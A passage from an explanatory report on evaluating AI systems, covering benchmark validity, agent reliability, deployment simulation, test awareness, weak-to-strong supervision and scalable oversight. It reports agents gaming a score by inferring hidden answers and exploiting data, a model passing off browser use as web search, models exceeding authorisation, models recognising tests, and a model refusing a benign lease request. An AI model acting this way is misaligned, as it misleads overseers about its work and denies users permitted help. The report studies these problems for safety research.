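None of the 15 submissions was ready to merge, but only four of them had passed the tests. With so few passing submissions, the true share of passing code that was ready to merge could still have been as high as 53%.

The follow-up study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was much larger. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR treated 68% as the best score a model could expect, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would get an adjusted score of 50%.

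Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader. Maintainers rejected some patches for style, but others because they broke other code or did not fix the issue. The tests rarely failed a valid patch. When maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues, they found a valid patch for only one of those issues.

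METR's error bars understate the uncertainty in the size of the gap because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which comes from only 47 human patches. The true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score in the example anywhere from 62% down to 42%. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate for current models may be quite different.

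One response is to build the maintainers' standards into the test, as the company Cognition did with FrontierCode, a benchmark it published in June (AI Beat, 2026). More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours building its tasks, with rubrics for deciding whether they would merge the result.

### What a benchmark measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot measure traits such as personality directly. A SWE-bench score is good evidence that a model can write patches that pass tests, but weaker evidence that it can do a software developer's job.

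For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Almost every benchmark had at least one weakness. About 22% did not define what they were measuring, and nearly half of the definitions that the others gave were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. The reviewers often disagreed about how to classify a benchmark, so the percentages are approximate. The review also left out benchmarks that companies had released without publishing them at these conferences.

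A test can measure extra skills or miss part of the skill it is meant to measure. A mathematics test that requires answers in a strict format also measures whether the model can follow formatting instructions. An exam written for students without calculators uses convenient numbers, so it can't show how a model handles awkward ones. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the extra skills separately and sampling questions from the whole range of tasks that a claim about the model covers.

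Comparing scores across tests also helps show whether the tests measure a real ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two signs that they do. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability give similar results, and discriminant validity means that those results can be distinguished from the results of tests of other abilities. If models' scores on four mathematics tests correlated as closely with their scores on a reading test as with each other, the mathematics tests might be measuring general ability or reading.

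Safety is especially hard to measure. Osborne and Barez (2026) write in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* that better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI are urgently needed. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends multiplying the likelihood of a failure by its severity instead of only counting failures. A simple count would give an agent that deletes a database the same score as one that sends a rude email.

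### Repeats, rewording and confidence

A valid test can still mislead if it runs each task only once and in one wording. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models more thoroughly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, using 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

They ran each task five times to measure consistency. If p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task:

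Outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

An agent's consistency on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time. One completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 on every attempt, so its consistency is 1, and users can learn which tasks not to give it. The other has an 80% chance of success on every task. Over many runs its consistency is 0.36, and it has only a 33% chance of completing a given task five times in a row.

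Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their results vary more.

To measure robustness to rewording, the researchers had GPT-4o reword each instruction five ways without changing its meaning. They divided accuracy on the new versions by accuracy on the original, capping the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy fell from 80% to 72% would score 0.9. Most models still performed well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format, but some were much more sensitive to rewording than others. This sensitivity matters in real use because a company's staff will phrase their requests differently.

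After each agent finished a task, the researchers also asked how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration measures whether confidence matches the success rate, and discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which results to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

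Overall, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. The study covers just two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and a different setup could change the results. Scores on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page improved significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to the agent's setup, environments and token limits, according to the page's change log. A company whose agents have different tools or budgets from those in a published test can't assume they will get the same score.

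How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person approves its actions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be a useful assistant if a person approves everything it does, but would be unacceptable if it issued refunds on its own.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has users can take its test cases from their conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

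1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use a language model to count how often the replies show each type of misbehaviour.
4. After release, count the same types in real replies and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to forecast misbehaviour by replaying conversations. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 types of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. They compared the method with OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past. Among the types whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of change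 in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the existing test. The median forecast from replaying conversations was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

But for GPT-5.4, replaying conversations did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Nine of the 20 rates had barely changed, which made that assumption hard to beat. Replaying conversations gave the closer estimate for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method is therefore most useful for detecting changes, which are what developers most need to know about before a release.

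The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find out why forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply again, in simulation, to conversations it had already had in real use. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any large difference from its real replies had to come from the simulation. The simulation was the main cause of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

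The same graders counted misbehaviour before and after release, so a forecast could match the rate measured after release even if both were wrong. If the graders missed half of all cases, for example, both would be half the true rate. These ChatGPT forecasts also excluded business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tools may change real files or websites. OpenAI gave another model the original code and records of earlier tool responses and had it imitate the tools. With this information, simulated sessions passed as real about half the time in a direct comparison, up from 12%. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It produced about half as many high-severity warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

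Outsiders rarely have access to users' conversations with a company's AI. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public conversations could replace them in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Forecasts of misalignment based on 100,000 conversations from the public collection WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to detect a large change, but not a small one.

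### Leaked tests

A model trained on a test's questions may have memorized the answers. Bean and colleagues cite research in which models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and conclude that the original questions had probably leaked into training data. Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, reports that OpenAI said in February that leaks and faults in the tests now make SWE-bench Verified less useful for measuring leading models' progress. Answers can also leak during a test. In METR's 18-task study, several agents found the human solution online, and METR had to exclude those runs.

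Testing a model on new questions of the same kind can reveal that the public questions leaked into its training data. If a model gets 90% of 400 public questions right but only 78% of 400 new ones, the 12-point gap is far too large to be chance, but the new questions might be harder. A tester can check this by giving both sets to a model trained before the public questions appeared. If that model does equally well on both, a leak is the more likely explanation.

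Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find a test and remove it from their training data. Programs can also generate new questions each time a test is run. These measures don't fully protect a popular benchmark. Developers keep the training methods that raise scores on it, so models can become specialised in its kind of question without being trained on the questions themselves.

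Tests of behaviour have the same weakness. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. For example, OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If GPT-6 Astra was trained on similar situations, the 0% might show only that it had learned to pass that kind of test.

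Readers need to know how a test relates to a model's training. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's safety, and six days later added details of which alignment tests it had built after training. It also added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Models that recognise a test

Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI measures it in three ways. It asks a model whether a transcript came from a test or real use. It searches the model's written reasoning for statements that the model is being tested for alignment. It also looks for metagaming, which is any reasoning about oversight, such as how someone will grade the answer.

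These methods measure different things. A model may be able to identify a test when asked but never think about it otherwise, or it may recognise a test without writing this down. When asked, GPT-5.2 labelled almost 100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often as it mislabelled real ones, so it apparently could not tell the two apart.

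Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol did. Its awareness of being tested may have increased by more than this suggests, because it writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra before release, concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether it was aligned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, seems very good at aiming for what an AI grader will favour, which may differ from what the user intended. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement of test awareness.

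Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model can recognise the test. Suppose a safe model always passes, and an unsafe model that doesn't recognise the test passes 10% of the time. A pass then divides the odds that a model is unsafe by 10. Now suppose the unsafe model has an 80% chance of recognising the test, and always passes when it does. It passes 82% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), so a pass divides the odds by only about 1.2. Extra runs add evidence if the model recognises the test in only some of them, but not if the same clue gives the test away every time.

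The calculation assumes the worst about how an unsafe model behaves when it recognises a test, but recognition may make no difference. Testers can look for an effect by running the same tasks with and without an obvious clue, such as Steinhardt's example of a label announcing a safety evaluation. A model may, however, notice clues that the testers have missed. Failures remain more informative than passes, although a model might do something in an obvious exercise that it would not do in real use.

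Replayed conversations contain fewer clues that they are tests, but they can't replace tests of rare and dangerous situations. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Ordinary users also seldom give a model the chance to do serious damage, so testers have to invent such situations, which are easier to recognise as tests. The evidence is therefore likely to be weakest for the most serious risks. Reading a model's reasoning can help, but OpenAI warns that this will stop working if future models reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

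### From a test result to a claim about use

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone claims about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. The company could ask these questions about its agents before they start writing about leases.

1. State the claim about use. "The agents write good reports" is too vague to test. "Experts would approve at least 90% of next year's lease reports without substantial changes" gives the subject, the standard and the period.
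2. List the differences between the test and that use. The company tested cooling reports with fixed instructions. Next year the subject will be leases, staff will write their own requests, and the agents will search a different set of documents. The list should also cover whether the test reports were used in training and whether anything in the test revealed its purpose.
3. Test across the largest difference, meaning the one most likely to change the result. Here that is probably the subject, so experts could review 100 lease reports in full. If they approve 78, the margin of error is about 8 points, and the claim of 90% fails however well the agents write about cooling. If it is unclear which difference matters most, small trials that change one thing at a time can help.
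4. Keep sampling after release. If experts review 50 random reports a month and the true approval rate is 90%, each month's figure has a margin of about 8 points. Pooling three months reduces it to just under 5. The company should record its forecast in advance, as OpenAI did, and repeat the earlier steps whenever the model, tools or type of work changes.

Complaints from users are useful but can't replace a random sample. Mowshowitz reports mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. Such feedback can reveal faults that benchmarks missed. But people who comment publicly may not be typical users, and users can't report errors they haven't noticed. A manager who acts on a wrong figure in a lease report may not find out for years. An expert reviewing a random sample of reports has a chance of catching the error that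 month.

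## Whether a weaker checker can oversee a stronger system

Expert review of a random sample works only if the experts can recognise a bad report. To study oversight of systems more capable than any expert, researchers use a weaker model to represent the human supervisors and a stronger model to represent the system they supervise.

### Learning from a less capable teacher

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a stronger model on labels from a weaker one. Researchers first train the weak model on correct answers, then have it label new questions. They train the strong model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also train a copy of the strong model on correct answers, which gives a ceiling for comparison. The performance gap recovered (PGR), which Kenton and colleagues used to score debate training, here takes the weak model as its baseline:

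PGR = (trained model − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

Suppose the weak model judges 60% of the company's reports correctly, and the strong model would reach 90% if it were trained on correct verdicts. When it is trained on the weak model's verdicts instead, it reaches 75%. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak model, and a negative PGR means it did worse.

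A student model can outperform its teacher because it learned a lot about the subject in earlier training, so the teacher's labels mainly show it what the task is. If the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern, the student cannot easily learn them and tends to rely on its earlier training. But it can learn a consistent mistake, such as approving every report that mentions an outside engineer. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is an average, so it doesn't show whether the student's remaining mistakes were learned from the teacher in this way.

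Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a test of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, using a method that reinforced GPT-4's confident predictions even when they differed from the labels. The trained model performed close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. The methods worked much less well for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

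Burns and colleagues also warned that the test may be too easy for two reasons. Future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's. GPT-4 was also trained on a great deal of human writing about the tasks it was tested on, but nobody will have written down the answers to questions that only a superhuman system can solve.

### Nine agents working on the problem

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents find better methods of weak-to-strong supervision. The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong one was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

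Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The agents shared their findings and code. They couldn't see the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a server that returned the PGR.

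The setup of the comparison favoured the agents. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they had 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' time. The researchers also tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

Most of the methods in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the experiment, try to identify the most reliable weak labels. One method trained the strong model first on the half of the examples where the weak model was most confident, then on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another kept the half whose labels best fitted how the strong model internally grouped similar examples, and reached 0.75. A more complicated method gave more weight to labels that agreed with a signal inside the strong model, then rewarded the model for making the same choice regardless of which reply came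 first, and reached 0.93.

The agents did best when each began with a different, vaguely worded research direction. Without these directions, they soon settled on similar ideas, although they still reached almost three times the researchers' PGR. They were less effective when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer try a small experiment before committing to a large one.

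The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to new subjects, adjusting only the settings. The better one had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in code. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code. A method like this needs a strong model whose untrained guesses already tend to be right, and the agents could not tell from their score whether that would be true elsewhere.

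A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, produced a 0.5-point improvement, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method used as the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78. Wen and colleagues found the untrained model's preferences too weak to correct the labels. They suspect their way of eliciting those preferences was too crude, since they tried only a forced choice between two replies.

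### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem. Some exploited patterns in the data that revealed the answers, and some ran the code they were supposed to judge. Others worked out hidden answers from the server's scores, or trained many copies of a model and kept the one that scored highest by luck. The researchers had predicted none of these methods, and when they blocked one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

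Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so even legitimate methods were partly selected for doing well on that test set, and the 0.97 is probably too high. The 0.94 in mathematics is better evidence because the agents did not develop the method on those questions.

Anthropic chose this problem because it has an objective score. The company suggests that a method that worked across many subjects could train agents to judge research that is harder to score. The developer would then be relying on the method where nobody can calculate its PGR.

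### Failures that already have benchmarks

Anthropic's next experiment dealt with faults that developers want to remove, rather than a puzzle about supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that worked on ten such faults, including deception, inventing claims that a source doesn't support, and sycophancy, which means giving way to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to train a small open model.

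The researchers scored each method on a benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on all of them. Closing 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives 20%, instead of the ordinary average of 25%, and making no progress on one gives zero. They rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

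For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. Results from optimising for a single benchmark did not carry over, which is a good reason to measure a fault in several ways.

The researchers also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the people had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

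The check for lost abilities could detect only large losses. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the check because the tests were too small to rule out chance.

In most of this work, a very capable model repaired much weaker ones, but in one experiment the model doing the repair was slightly weaker than the one being repaired. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on Epoch AI's general capability index, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best contained only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training.

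This is encouraging, but the two models were almost equally capable, and the early version had already had some alignment training. Sonnet 5 also had a score to aim at. The experiment is evidence that a slightly weaker model can find useful training data when an audit can measure the result, but it doesn't show that the model would notice a fault the audit missed.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent retrained the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspected case. The agents ran on the same model, so they may have shared the checker's blind spots. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

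### Tasks without an objective score

Bowkis and others (2026) argue that automated research can be dangerous when people have to judge the results. If the judges miss an agent's error, later work may depend on it. Chen and colleagues contrast this with their benchmarks, where a method that fails to reduce deception usually gets a low score however well the agent argues for it.

Suppose the company asks its agents to write the case for releasing a new model. Reviewers have no answer key for whether the model is safe enough. If they tend to approve cases that discuss many risks in an orderly way, training on their verdicts will teach the agents to write such cases, whether or not the agents have found the most serious risk.

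Benchmarks will also be missing for faults that nobody has seen yet or that were too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure. Other faults may appear only after an agent has worked for several days. Testing a remedy would then take days instead of half an hour, so Chen and colleagues expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### How the chance of success falls as the gap grows

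Weak-to-strong experiments usually compare one weak model with one strong model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, studied how the result changes with the difference in ability. They treated oversight as a game that either the overseer or the system wins, and used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results:

Chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − C) / 400))

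Here C is the overseer's rating and S is the system's. The overseer wins half the time if the ratings are equal and 9% of the time if the system is 400 points ahead.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" rated models in four games: debate, finding a backdoor planted in code, a wargame, and Mafia, in which players try to identify opponents who are hiding their roles. A model's rating in a game generally rose with its overall ability, but only within a range. Models below that range were too weak to play, and extra ability above it no longer helped. The overseer and the model it oversees could also improve at different rates. If each gain in overall ability helps a model hide a backdoor more than it helps another model find one, overseers will fall behind even when both sides use the latest model.

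One way to handle a large gap is to divide it into steps, so that people or a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger model, which then oversees the next one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. They estimated that this method would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% with backdoors and 9.4% in the wargame when the final system was 400 points more capable overall than the first overseer, and less often when the gap was larger.

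A simplified calculation shows why adding steps helps only up to a point. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable system because faults are easier to find than to hide. Suppose also that the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and that every step has to succeed.

| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
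|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

A smaller step is less likely to fail, but each added step is another chance to fail. Without the overseers' 400-point advantage, adding steps would lower the overall chance of success. For a 400-point gap, it would fall from 9% with one step to 6% with two. The calculation treats failures as independent, but if the overseers share a blind spot, the same trick could get past all of them.

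Game ratings can show which side gains more as models improve. If finding backdoors becomes harder with each generation, a developer can see the trend before relying on the method. The ratings cannot establish how a system would behave outside the range of models tested, because a straight trend may bend, as it does at both ends of the range in these games. They also come from games with clear rules and a known winner. The 51.7% for debate estimates how often the overseers would win that game. It is not the probability that a real system supervised through debate would be safe, because a deployed system might face thousands of checks or might need to get past only one.

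### Telling good work from persuasive bad work

Researchers disagree about whether any of these methods could work for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving debated this in August 2026. Yudkowsky has argued for many years that superintelligent AI would probably be catastrophic. Irving co-invented AI debate and is chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that studies the alignment of superintelligence. In gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky opens by claiming that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving indicates strong disagreement.

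But Irving doesn't think current methods are good enough. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that none of them definitely works at scale and that AI development should already have slowed down. So the two men seem to disagree mainly about whether people can solve the problem in time.

In the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued against relying on human judgement. He said that systems learn to exploit raters' predictable mistakes, and that any output powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI would be too complicated for people to check.

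Supporters of scalable oversight reply that reviewers can get help from a second system of equal ability, as in debate. In Google DeepMind's experiment, a critic kept a weaker judge accurate for longer, which gives this some support. But the solver's mathematics problems had known answers, which let the researchers discover that longer critiques ruined the training.

Irving accepts that obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither side can find, leave a serious gap in this reply. He expects they could affect every method of scalable oversight once systems pass the level that people can reliably supervise. He thinks researchers should look for methods that avoid the problem and prove when those methods work.

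Mathematical proofs are the clearest exception to Yudkowsky's argument. Nobody would have to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis persuasive, because a program could check it. Irving's organisation plans to use this by having AI systems prove theorems about oversight methods. People would still have to decide whether the mathematical model resembles a real system, because no program can check that.

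### What experiments below human level can reveal

Yudkowsky also argues in *AGI Ruin* that many of the worst problems will not appear until systems are dangerous. A model may behave well only because it has no chance of deceiving its developers. Good results with today's models would then be weak evidence of how a model that could deceive them would behave.

Irving agrees that there will be a sharp change as systems pass human ability, and gives an example from the board game Go. If a program trains long enough against one weak opponent, it learns moves that work only against that opponent and then loses badly to strong players. A system trained to satisfy human judges may go wrong in the same way, and training may not reveal the problem while the system is still weaker than the judges.

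He also thinks that debate experiments do not yet resemble the situation that matters. People can argue for hours and answer dozens of points, but models lose accuracy after a few exchanges. Rebuttals may have added little in recent experiments partly because the models were not good enough to use them.

The main argument on the other side is that good behaviour will carry over as models improve. Irving recalls that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, held this view when they worked together at OpenAI. On this view, a more capable model should understand more easily that a rule against racist answers also applies to poems. Irving responds with the example of Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. Sparrow had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions, but it readily wrote racist poems after the team trained it to write poetry.

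Sparrow is an old model, and newer ones make that mistake less often. In a more recent example from Irving, Anthropic's model Fable refused to help with his rental contract, apparently because it mistook the request for a cyberattack. These anecdotes are evidence that models can still misapply a rule in unfamiliar situations. They are much weaker evidence about what a superintelligent system would do, as are examples of models behaving well.

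Irving responds to the charge that experiments are uninformative by suggesting that researchers reproduce one expected obstacle on a small scale, instead of testing the most capable model available and hoping that the result holds. The Go example shows that this is possible, since anyone can study overfitting to a weak opponent without a superintelligent player. Researchers can also describe a superintelligent system mathematically and work out whether a method would succeed. Both approaches are limited to obstacles that somebody has thought of, so much of Yudkowsky's objection remains unanswered.

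Failures with small models are not conclusive either. Wen and colleagues report that their agents' reinforcement learning methods mostly failed, but suggest that they might work with more capable models. A developer who rejects every method that fails at small scale could discard some that would have worked later.

Irving thinks that a model close enough to good behaviour might help train a successor that is even closer, but that small faults might instead grow from one generation to the next. He doesn't know which is more likely, and none of the experiments above followed a series of models long enough to find out.

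Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and recently joined OpenAI's board, takes a position between these views. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find a solution during a period of very rapid progress. Someone would then have to check that solution, probably with little time and with help from the same systems.

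### What the laboratories use

Bodkin and colleagues state that there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. This fits the published evidence on debate, recursive reward modelling and weak-to-strong supervision. Google DeepMind's debate training and Sonnet 5's training of an early Opus 4.8 were both experiments, and the trial on Sonnet 4 brought no clear improvement.

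The statement is too broad if it covers every method in which models help supervise other models. Anthropic has said publicly since 2023 that it trains Claude with constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and compares outputs using written principles. Irving counts this as a form of scalable oversight. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was starting to bring critics like CriticGPT into its human labellers' work, but it was announcing a plan and did not document the finished system.

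Irving also believes labs have been training models on other models' critiques for tasks without a clear answer. He has not worked at a lab during that period and says he does not know for certain. Labs publish little about how they train their best models, so a lack of documents about a method is weak evidence that they don't use it.

### Auditing the people instead of the output

Bodkin and colleagues propose a check on whether people still understand the work they approve. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work done by models, and that he barely looks at code. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it without.

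In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose one piece of a laboratory's research, such as a completed experiment or a change to how it trains models. The people responsible then explain it in a meeting, without help from AI. No one person needs to understand all of it, but someone in the group must understand each important part.

The required depth depends on the subject:

- The group needs a thorough understanding of the design, what the code does and how the work was carried out.
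- It needs to be familiar with the main findings and how they were analysed.
- It does not have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally understands.

If the group fails, it must stop developing that work and any release that depends on it until it has corrected the problem. The group can appeal. After repeated failures, the laboratory would suspend the unit's permission to release anything, withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Bodkin and colleagues distinguish this from existing proposals for pauses, which depend on what a model can do or how much computing power a developer uses.

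Auditors would examine only a sample, which is enough to find a widespread problem. If 10% of a laboratory's projects are ones that nobody understands, 20 random audits have an 88% chance of including at least one. If only one project in 1,000 is like this, the chance is 2%. Auditors could improve on random selection by choosing the projects that could do the most harm.

A team could also understand its experiment well enough to explain it perfectly and still have overlooked the fault that makes the result wrong. The audit is best suited to cases where people could understand the work but no longer have time to read it all. If AI systems begin to produce designs that no expert can follow, an honest audit would fail every team and development would stop. A laboratory under pressure from competitors would then have a strong reason to lower the standard.
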